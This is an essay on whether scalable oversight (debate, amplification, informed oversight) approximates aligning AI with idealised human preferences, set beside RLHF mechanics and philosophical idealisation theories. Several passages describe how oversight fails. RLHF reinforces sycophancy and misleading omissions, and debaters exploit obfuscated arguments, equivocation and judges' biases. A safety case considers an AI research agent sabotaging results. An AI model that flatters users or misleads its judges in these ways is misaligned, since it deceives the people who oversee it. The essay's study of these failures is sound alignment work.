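# Idealised human preferences as a basis for AI alignment

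## Preferences, human feedback and the claim about scalable oversight

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things this could mean following: a person's instructions, the intentions behind those instructions, the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, or moral values. Developers have relied heavily on preferences, partly because they can learn a lot by asking people which of two answers they like better. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

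But what people like can depend on a mistake, on pressure from someone else, or on the wording of the question. Some researchers therefore propose aligning AI with idealised preferences, which are the preferences a person would have without specified defects such as false beliefs. An idealisation procedure is any rule or process that leads from a person's actual preferences to the idealised ones, and there is no agreed procedure. However, one argument is that scalable oversight, a line of technical work that helps people judge AI output they could not judge alone, already does something very similar to idealising preferences.

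### Three kinds of preference

To prefer something is to favour it over something else, whereas someone can desire a holiday without comparing it to anything. In his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks (2025), the director of the Center for AI Safety, distinguishes three kinds of preference. A person's revealed preferences are those an observer infers from her choices. If she takes X when Y is also available, the observer infers that she prefers X to Y. Her stated preferences are those she would report if asked. Her idealised preferences are those she would have if suitably informed. Revealed and stated preferences are both evidence of her actual preferences, meaning what she now wants or chooses, even if it rests on errors.

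Suppose that Anna pays 3 per cent of her salary into a workplace pension, and her employer matches her contributions up to 6 per cent. She has left the rate alone for five years, so her revealed preference is for 3 per cent. When the pension provider surveys her on how much she would like to save, she ticks 10 per cent, partly because that seems the responsible answer. She also wrongly believes that she would lose her employer's contributions if she changed jobs, when under the rules of her scheme they are hers from the first day. Had she known this and gone through her household budget, she would have settled on 6 per cent. If she asked an AI assistant what to do about her pension, an assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences could defend any of these three rates.

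Relying on people's choices avoids having to guess what they want and carries less risk of paternalism. But as Hendrycks points out, a choice shows a preference between things as the person understands them. Someone who buys a used car that turns out to be defective did not prefer a defective car. Nor does a smoker who wants to quit show with each cigarette that he thinks smoking is best for him, and some of Anna's five years may be plain procrastination. Her survey answer avoids that problem, because people asked at a distance from temptation give in to it less, but people also tend to report what sounds admirable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people have scaled them down to fit poor circumstances.

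The 6 looks best of the three, though this depends on how far one idealises her preferences. Hendrycks requires the person to be "suitably informed" and Gabriel requires her to be rational and informed, while *Preferences*, a study page that accompanies Hendrycks's textbook, requires perfect information and judgement. By the weakest of these standards, Anna reaches 6 after learning one fact about the scheme and spending an hour on her budget. With perfect information, she would also know how her investments will perform and how long she will live, and she might then choose 2 or 20.

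Each kind of preference has a corresponding training technique. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour, so it relies on revealed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says that attempts to correct for cognitive biases while learning what someone wants might count as a search for informed preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became famous with ChatGPT, relies on stated preferences.

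### How ratings become a reward

That technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that human raters are predicted to prefer. Lambert describes three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow a user's question. Raters then compare its outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on their comparisons. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

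In an early version of training from human feedback, described in Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), raters watched pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour. They could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. With language models, raters read two answers to the same prompt. They often mark a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the mark to a choice between A and B before training on it.

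The reward model gives every answer a number, r. Statisticians have an old formula for turning such numbers into predictions about comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability that the rater will choose A is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88 per cent and 2.13 if it was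 12 per cent.

This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every answer's reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the score as an absolute measure. In the last step of RLHF, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is at best a proxy for the raters' verdicts, so optimising it too much produces answers that score well but are not good. Developers therefore add penalties that keep the model from changing too much during this step.

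### Where the defects get in

A rater's false belief can affect which answer they prefer. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to Anna's question. Answer A advises her to stay at 3 per cent, since she would lose the employer's money on changing jobs anyway. Answer B advises 6 per cent and explains the rule correctly. If 70 of the raters share Anna's mistake and choose A, the reward gap that best fits the data is 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. Carelessness does much less damage. If every rater knew the rule and preferred B, but a fifth of the clicks were random, about 90 would still choose B and the gap would be 2.2 in B's favour. Random error shrinks the gap, whereas a shared false belief can reverse it, and hiring another thousand raters with the same belief would only make the estimate of the reversed gap more precise. Hendrycks mentions a common case in which raters may mark down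 things that are true but inconvenient.

Manipulation can enter training through the text that raters read. Hendrycks describes an AI adviser that presents a seemingly complete list of options but omits the one it does not want the user to consider. An answer that set out "your three options" for Anna but omitted the employer's matching offer might seem clear and well organised, and a rater who did not know about the offer would have no reason to mark it down. At the rating stage, such an answer may be an accident. The final stage of training is more worrying because it reinforces whatever raised the score. If tidy omissions or flattery raised it, the model will produce more of them, even if no one at the company intended this. Lambert counts sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth, among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

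One place where the presentation of the options matters is inside the answer. If Anna earns £2,000 a month, then, leaving tax aside, going from 3 to 6 per cent "costs you £60 a month" and also "adds £120 a month to your pension". Both descriptions are accurate. A rater who rejects the advice under the first description but favours it under the second shows a framing effect, which is a change in choice caused by how the same options are described. Lambert also lists biases towards longer answers, certain formatting, and whatever a good opening sentence introduces. These are framing effects only when the content is the same, and a longer answer usually has different content.

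The rating page itself can also affect the preferences that raters report. A scale with an even number of points removes the option of a tie, so a rater with no preference has to state one. Users may also think a model is less intelligent when it replies too quickly. Lambert says there has been little study of how such details affect raters.

The reward model receives raters' verdicts without the reasons behind them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that the method treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a superficial liking. The method also treats a well-informed choice the same as a mistaken one. Christiano and colleagues let raters say that they could not compare two clips, but left those comparisons out of the data, so the reward model learned nothing from the cases that raters knew they could not judge.

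Developers no longer use only RLHF to train a language model after its initial training. Where a program can check the model's answers, as in much of mathematics, they now also train the model on the results of those checks. No comparable check exists for answers about how much Anna should save.

### Scalable oversight and the claim

RLHF depends on people's ability to judge a system's output, and Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, say this judgement becomes less reliable as systems grow more capable. A rater may lack the time or ability to check a large program for hidden flaws or forecast a policy's effects in twenty years. Developers can choose raters more carefully, train them, and give them better reviewing tools, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this will fall short because human judgement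 has limits that no interface can remove. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight", refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that unaided humans cannot judge well. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Most of the methods use AI to help a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposing sides before the judge. The aim, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), is a reliable reward signal when supervisors are scarce or less capable than the system they supervise.

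The claim that scalable oversight amounts to idealising preferences comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which examines whether benchmarks that purport to measure AI safety measure anything apart from general capability. For most of the research areas it examines, the paper lists arguments for and against working on them, under a heading that calls them "dubious intuitive arguments". A two-sentence argument for scalable oversight, titled "Scalable Oversight as Idealized RLHF", describes it as "very similar to alignment with idealized preferences". According to this argument, normal human preferences are highly flawed, but idealised ones would not rest on false beliefs, manipulation or framing effects, and so are suitable for alignment.

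Ren and colleagues do not endorse this argument. They printed the lists to show how easily one can find a plausible verbal argument on either side, and they paired this one with the objection that scalable oversight is simply capabilities research for a later stage of AI development. They base their own verdict on correlations between benchmark scores. Earlier in the same paper, in a list of reasons not to work on alignment to human preferences, idealised preferences appear as "theoretically attractive" but "not practically computable". Together, the two lists imply that scalable oversight is very similar to something that nobody can compute in practice.

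Hendrycks wrote both lists, according to the paper's note on contributions, and his textbook has nearly the same sentence about what idealised preferences would be free of. The textbook's sentence is about idealised preferences alone, and it also lists weakness of will. The paper may omit this defect only for brevity, but the omission suits the comparison with oversight. Better help could teach a judge the rule about the employer's share, whereas it is harder to see how that help would get Anna to fill in the form.

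On a charitable reading, the claim is about who supplies the comparisons. The formula and the training are the same as in RLHF, but the reward model learns from assisted judges instead of unaided raters. If the assistance reveals the scheme's rule, the 70 who chose answer A now choose B, and the reward moves towards what Anna would want if she knew better. Theorists of oversight sometimes make a similar assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats our "true preferences" as a function that is hard for humans to compute and easy for an AI. On that assumption, the objection that idealised preferences are not computable would apply only to people working unaided. But this presupposes that such a function exists.

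Three questions remain. The first is whether the resemblance holds. Telling a judge the rules of a pension scheme removes a false belief, but the system that explains the rules also chooses the wording and order, and it could mislead the judge. Even a judge who can now say which answer is correct has not necessarily said what Anna wants. The second is whether anyone can define the ideal, since "suitably informed" and "perfect information" might already lead Anna to different rates. The third is why idealised preferences should have any weight in deciding what AI systems ought to do, a point Gabriel finds unclear for revealed preferences. If Anna, who has never gone through the figures, tells the assistant to leave her at 3 per cent, someone has to explain why the wishes of an Anna who had gone through them should count for more.

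## The case that oversight methods approximate an informed judge

The claim that scalable oversight approximates idealising preferences has better support than Ren and colleagues' two sentences, because some people who design oversight methods describe their aim in very similar terms. In 2025 Google DeepMind defined the aim of what it calls amplified oversight as getting human feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as the human could give if she understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the correct decision.

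No real rater will meet these conditions, so the definition, like that of idealised preferences, concerns what someone would say if she were better placed. The conditions correspond to the two halves of Gabriel's "rational and informed", but Google DeepMind is more specific about how much the person has to know. She has to know the system's own reasons. If Anna asks an assistant about her pension and it answers from the rules of the scheme, an ideal overseer knows those rules too. The overseer need not know how long Anna will live, because the assistant does not have that information either. The drawback is that the overseer may inherit the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant had the rule about the employer's contributions wrong, understanding its reasons would not by itself be enough for the overseer to notice.

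Under informed oversight, overseers know everything that an AI system knew when it produced its outputs, and are always right to endorse those outputs. Google DeepMind argues that this would be enough to rule out misalignment. Amplified oversight is a reduced form of informed oversight that attempts this for one output at a time. The AI system has to help, since by assumption it acts for reasons that people would not understand unaided. For example, even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages drafted by an AI system. If a second system points to a flaw in a few lines, she can quickly see whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract.

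Even an informed judge may be biased. Google DeepMind notes that psychologists have documented biases that lead people to decisions they would not endorse on deeper reflection. It expects some of these to affect raters, such as a tendency to agree or to give too much weight to whatever came first. It suggests either avoiding situations in which bias is extreme, or modelling how people's judgements go wrong and using that model to infer from a rater's verdict what she really favours. The second approach is the closest in its account to idealising preferences, because the developer replaces the rater's verdict with an estimate of a better one. But the developer then needs some way of knowing which verdict is better.

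### Debate and the informed verdict

Much of the theory of oversight concerns debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each system only for winning. Each system chooses its own answer rather than being assigned a false one to defend, and both may choose the same answer. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

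The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, Alice and Bob do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can and looking for details that the other missed. Irving and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge thinks Bali sounds warmer and leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

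Bob's last reply corrects a false belief about passports, and the judge then chooses according to her own taste for warm places, which neither debater tries to change. Idealising her preferences would also correct the belief and keep the taste, if a false belief were their only defect. The example also shows that a little information can be worse than none. The judge favoured Bali before anyone mentioned passports and favours it again at the end, but if the debate had stopped after Alice's objection, she would have gone to Alaska because of a problem that an express application solves.

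The judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the cost of the flight. A short exchange can stand in for all the others, because each side chooses the line of argument that serves it best. If there were a stronger objection to Bali, Alice would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go between two professionals, where an amateur who could not assess a single move can still see who won, and the winner is probably the better player. The hope is that, with good enough debaters, the judge, though still uninformed, gives the verdict she would have given if she had been informed.

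An analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, makes this more precise. Replace the human judge with a quick computer program, H, which reads the question q and the debaters' moves and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. When each side has one move, Alice can win if

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

which means that she has some move x that survives every possible reply y. Without any debaters, H could settle only the problems that it can solve directly. With one system proposing answers, it could also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each extra move in a debate adds another "for some" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of moves can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with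 a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 79,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 79,000, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice has to split that half again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. With that one test and some addition, she reaches the same verdict as if she had tested all million numbers.

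The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge for whom the best play leads to the right answer. It does not follow that a human is such a judge. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which Irving and colleagues list among their reasons to worry. They suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote among judges, selecting better judges, or training them.

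### A person who consults copies of herself

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, also described a recursive way of extending someone's judgement, called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). Suppose Anna has an hour to decide how much to save. She can send questions to copies of herself, each of whom also has an hour. One works out what the employer pays in, another what happens to that money if Anna leaves, and a third what the household spent last year. Each copy can pass parts of her question to further copies, and so on. Anna then reads the replies and decides. Each of them works for at most an hour, but together they can do as much thinking as the question needs.

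HCH may look even closer to idealised preferences than debate, since every judgement in it is Anna's. Nobody can copy Anna, but a training method called amplification imitates HCH. Irving and colleagues describe a human breaking a question into subquestions, the AI system answering them, and the human combining those answers to resolve the original question. The system then trains on the result so that it can answer that kind of question directly and help with harder ones. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related proposal called factored cognition, in which a human splits a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

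In theory, recursion of this kind and debate can settle the same problems, but they fail in different ways. Basic amplification depends on the human to think of the right subquestions. If Anna never thinks to ask whether she would keep her employer's contributions, her copies may not either, since they all start with the same false belief. In a debate, the side arguing for 6 per cent has a reason to bring it up. Debate can also be shorter. If the judge can compare any two destinations, one proposal and one counterproposal are enough to find the best holiday, because Bob will name a better place if there is one. Amplification would have to compare the destinations in pairs, which takes six rounds for 64 of them. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain these advantages if developers trained the part that asks the subquestions to act as an opponent.

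### What people would want on reflection

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the most explicit link between debate and idealisation. Irving and Askell take human values to be, roughly, whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". The correction is necessary because people often answer questions about their values badly, since they have biases, may lack specialist knowledge, and face some questions that need more reasoning than a person can do. Irving and Askell believe a right answer still exists in such cases. They imagine someone who has had help avoiding her biases, has access to all the world's knowledge, and can think for as long as she likes. Alignment could then mean agreement with the answer she would give.

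They call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers generally use for the state someone reaches by adjusting her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. They present debate as an algorithm meant to approximate it. The developer asks a person whether she prefers A to B in the light of a certain argument, rather than just whether she prefers A to B. This seems clearly to be a proposal to align AI with idealised preferences, and it came five years before Ren and colleagues published their two sentences.

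However, Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is a well-defined concept for humans, and they cite the economist Robert Sugden's warning that a person is not a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing someone's errors might not reveal any definite set of preferences for debate to approximate.

Irving and Askell also expect debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument she could not have invented, and who changes her mind when someone points out a bias, will do better with debaters than without. A prejudiced judge who enjoys hearing her prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and could end up judging worse than she would alone. They therefore suspect that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. They call this only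 an intuition and add that the threshold may vary by question, so even strong judges might fall below it on many questions.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The bet on refuting lies assumes that the honest side can find the lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which it can't. Suppose Alice wants to show that Anna should stay at 3 per cent. She presents a 300-step projection of Anna's finances to the age of 90. Every step sounds plausible, but one is false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, but finding the false step would take more computation than he can do. If he has to challenge one step and picks at random, he has a 1 in 300 chance of being right. Alice may not know which step is false either, and she doesn't need to. According to the paper, arguments like this arose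 naturally in earlier experiments.

The proposed fix changes what each side has to do. Alice, now the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they continue the debate on that subclaim. If her projection contains a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and Alice loses because she cannot show that any particular probability is too low.

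Under the paper's assumptions, an honest estimator beats a dishonest prover on average with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims would not change the conclusion much. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 independent subclaims all being true. If each has a probability of 99 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of 82 per cent. If each has a probability of 95 per cent, that falls to 36 per cent. Bob could defeat an argument like this even if it were correct. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

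Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement, because human judgements are imprecise and one should distrust an argument that depends on combining many of them exactly. That seems right for a computer program or a proof. It fits personal decisions less well, since the case for moving house may well consist of many small considerations that together only narrowly favour it. The protocol would tend to reject such a case.

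The proofs also treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. They show how a protocol can use the judge's verdicts on a few small questions to answer a large one. If those verdicts are wrong, the protocol will carry the errors into its answer to the large question.

### What a safety case assumes about the judge

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about this dependence in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest.

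One argument that debate rewards correct answers uses a hypothetical computation, M, which would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on every path through them. M would take too much computation to run. The argument therefore holds only if debate gives nearly the same answers as M with less computation, and if M's answers would be mostly true.

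M is the nearest thing in the theory of debate to a fully informed judge, but no single person in it hears all the arguments. Its answer combines a huge number of separate rulings. Buhl and colleagues mention that a debater could exploit this by using a word in different senses in different parts of the argument, and judges who saw only the ends of the branches might not notice. A version of Anna who had thought everything through might catch this.

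For M's answers to be true, the human judgements that go into it also have to be good. Random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors would not, and debaters could learn to exploit them by appealing to people's biases or emotions. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the errors in trial debates. In mathematics, one can compare the verdicts with known answers, though success might not carry over to other subjects, where one can only check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgements to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They limit the case to questions about AI research, where they expect people to have less systematic bias, and exclude questions that involve value judgements.

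Even this case for debate requires a judge whose answers to small questions are already largely free of systematic error. This is a much weaker assumption than idealised preferences, and if it holds, debate could extend good judgement from small questions to large ones. But the case leaves open whether debate can correct a judge who makes systematic errors on small questions.

### Matching defects to devices

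Oversight methods match idealisation most closely in correcting false beliefs. In a debate, each side has a reason to correct any false belief of the judge's that would make it lose, as Bob does with the passport. This works only if that side knows the truth and the judge can recognise it. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, they may share a false belief, and then neither will correct it. When the judge is limited by time or reasoning ability, oversight methods divide the question, either among copies of the person or by narrowing a debate to one disputed step.

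Debate guards against manipulation mainly by giving the debaters opposing rewards. An assistant that offers Anna "your three options" and leaves out the employer's matching contributions will lose if its opponent mentions them. Irving and colleagues also propose telling judges to penalise misleading behaviour once the other side has exposed it. In case an AI system could talk someone into doing something dangerous by text alone, they suggest keeping statements short, so that it would need many of them and the opponent would have time to warn the judge. These defences require the debaters to be about equally strong and the judge to recover once warned. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetoric can still work on human judges when an opponent is present.

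Framing effects are harder to deal with. If Alice tells Anna that moving from 3 to 6 per cent costs £60 a month, Bob can reply that it adds £120 a month to her pension, so that Anna hears both descriptions. But Bob will say this only if it helps him win, and the rules do not require anyone to describe the options neutrally. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which truths to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater with several honest ways of winning can choose the one that also serves some other purpose. Google DeepMind's proposal to model people's biases and correct for them is aimed more directly at this problem, but to use it here, a developer would need to know what Anna would choose without any framing.

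Neither debate nor amplification has a device for weakness of will.

### Where the resemblance stops

Even if all these methods worked, they would improve people's verdicts on AI outputs without necessarily changing what people want. A smoker may correctly judge that the answer advising him to quit is the best one and still want a cigarette. Debaters can also treat the judge's preferences as given. In a second version of the holiday debate, used by Irving and Askell, one side objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies with a fact about the judge, that she prefers too hot to too cold.

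Whether this matters depends on who the judge is. If Anna judges the answers to her own question, her informed verdict is arguably what an idealised preference is supposed to be, even if she is still tempted to act against it. But in ordinary training the judge is a stranger whose task is to reward true and useful information. An informed stranger's verdict reflects what the stranger thinks would be useful to Anna, and the stranger may care more about security in old age than Anna would even if she were fully informed.

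Another difference is that people actually carry out a protocol, whereas idealised preferences are those a person would have in circumstances that never arise. Ren and colleagues' objection that idealised preferences are "not practically computable" therefore does not apply to a debate, which ends after a fixed number of statements with a verdict that a developer can use. But the verdict depends on the particular debaters, judge and rules, and someone has to show that it matches the ideal. Developers can compare verdicts with known answers for questions such as the number of primes below a million, but nobody has a list of what people would want after unlimited reflection. The best available sign of a match may be that the judge's opinion converges. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for her opinion at several points and say that the method is not working if each new statement still changes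 her mind at the end, although a judge can also settle firmly on the wrong answer.

The deepest difference is that the theory of debate assumes each question has a right answer. The number of primes below a million, for example, doesn't depend on what Alice and Bob argue. In the proofs, the judge is a function that always gives the same ruling on the same debate. But there may be no fact about how many restaurant meals at 40 Anna's comfort at 80 is worth until she decides, and she might decide differently on another day. Irving and colleagues leave some room for this by letting Alice argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob then has to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. A good debate could therefore end by finding that the question has no answer, which is better than reaching a false one.

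Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing about values even at reflective equilibrium. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they suggest that the AI system can look for an action that is reasonable either way or leave the matter to further human deliberation, and they think inaction is usually a safe fallback. Inaction is probably safer than a drastic mistake, but it is not neutral. If the assistant waits until Anna has made up her mind, she stays at 3 per cent and misses out on £60 a month from her employer.

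## The case for defining the ideal directly: full information, ideal advisers and extrapolated volition

A developer who cannot say what Anna would want on reflection cannot tell how far a debate's verdict is from it. One alternative is to define the ideal first and then look for ways to get close to it. Philosophers have proposed such definitions for more than a century, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed one as the goal for a superintelligent AI system.

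### Desires that survive the facts

Subjectivists about well-being hold that something is good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that people can want things by mistake and can also fail to want things that would benefit them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple might have no desire to try it, though he would love it. The most influential subjectivists therefore appeal to the desires people would have if they were informed. Sobel traces this approach to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, which holds that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one, moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being.

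In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, sums up this process in Brandt's phrase "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". The person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and nobody tells her what to value. If Anna wants to stay at 3 per cent only because she thinks she would otherwise lose her employer's contributions, that desire will not survive, but it may if she wants to stay there because she loves eating out.

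Philosophers disagree about how much Anna would have to know. Murphy (1999) notes in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and, more recently, Peter Railton require perfect or full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts. An assistant could give Anna the facts Brandt requires, such as the scheme's rules, typical returns and the life expectancy of women her age. Full information may better describe what would turn out best for her, but an assistant cannot follow a standard that depends on facts nobody has.

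Brandt's vividness requirement causes more trouble. Anna could picture herself at 80 in a cold flat, or the summers abroad that the same money would buy. Both pictures may be accurate, but they push her in opposite directions. Velleman (1988) raises a problem of this kind in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. People can only consider facts through some representation, such as words or images, and two representations of the same facts may move them differently. If so, the facts alone do not determine which desires survive.

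### Why the ideal self gives advice

Defining what is good for a person as what she would want if fully informed can give the wrong answer, because informing her changes her and can change what she needs. For example, a fully informed Anna would have no use for a leaflet about her pension scheme, but the leaflet would help the actual Anna. Philosophers call this sort of mistake the conditional fallacy.

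Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposed an account that, according to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he designed to escape this problem. Take an actual person A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and flawless reasoning about means. Call the result A+. What matters is not what A+ wants for himself but what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's position:

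$$x \text{ is good for } A \iff A^{+} \text{ would want } A \text{ to want } x \text{ in } A\text{'s circumstances}$$

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids. What the informed Lonnie would want for him depends on facts about his body, so Lonnie can be wrong about it.

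In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly argues that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. In a later paper he illustrates this with the philosopher Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would feel no such urge, and he would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, he may well lose control and hit his opponent. His fully rational self, knowing this, would want him to smile and leave the court.

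A role model shows what a better person would do in their own condition, whereas an adviser takes account of the actual person's condition. A perfectly rational Anna would review her contributions every January. The real Anna has not changed the rate for five years, so an AI assistant that treated the rational Anna as a role model would send her an annual reminder that she would ignore. Her adviser would want her to sign up once for automatic increases. The adviser model can therefore help with weakness of will, unlike debate and amplification.

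Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She explains that they appeal partly because they seem to make very different lives comparable. If Anna cannot say whether she would be better off as a nurse or a sculptor, there may still be a fact about which her adviser would choose for her, even though she cannot consult the adviser.

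### Extrapolating everyone at once

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea to the whole of humanity. He begins with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but he wants box B in the sense Yudkowsky cares about. An AI system that understood this could help Fred better than one that gave him the box he asked for.

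For humanity, the system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The first two conditions resemble those of Brandt and Railton. The third adds people's desires about their own desires, and the fourth adds the influence of other people, whose arguments and company would change what each person wants. The system would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree, and Yudkowsky wanted it to require more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. One of his aims was to avoid locking in the programmers' own moral views.

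He also describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. Spread means that its outcome may be hard to predict. Muddle means that a person's extrapolated wishes conflict with one another. Distance is how far the result lies from anything that the present person could recognise or have explained to her. These measures are useful because they are matters of degree. If almost every extrapolated Anna wants her employer's matching contributions, the spread is small and an assistant can help her get them. If the extrapolated Annas disagree about whether she should retire at 58 or 70, the assistant should leave the matter alone.

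But Yudkowsky did not supply a method of making the prediction. He also could not avoid some of the choices he hoped to leave to the extrapolation, since someone has to decide whose wishes count and which people are imagined growing up together. Ren and colleagues' objection about computability is a strong one here.

### Correcting a means and changing an end

Fred's diamond is an easy case for idealisation because he has one clear aim and a false belief about how to achieve it. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, argues that most of what idealisation has to do is harder. His best guess had been that what is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes she would have after some idealisation procedure, and he lists eight cases that seem to support this view.

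In one example, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred found out, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. He would lose nothing he valued, because he wanted to make a conscious animal happy, and taking a robot to the park never did that.

Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she did not have it. She is not mistaken about him, and more information might only help her hurt him. An idealisation procedure that removes the desire favours one of Harriet's attitudes over another. Most people would welcome this, but they would be relying on a view about which attitude should prevail.

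The other cases also involve more than a mistake about means. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap her holiday tickets accordingly. On reflection she would give up one of these preferences, but no fact about the three cities determines which. Denny would rather buy a grand piano than give $10,000 to a malaria charity, though he knows the donation would probably save several lives. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would donate. Carlsmith thinks Alfred's is basically the only one of the eight cases that is straightforwardly about means. He suspects that idealisation appeals to people partly because they have this simple kind of case in mind and then accept the rest.

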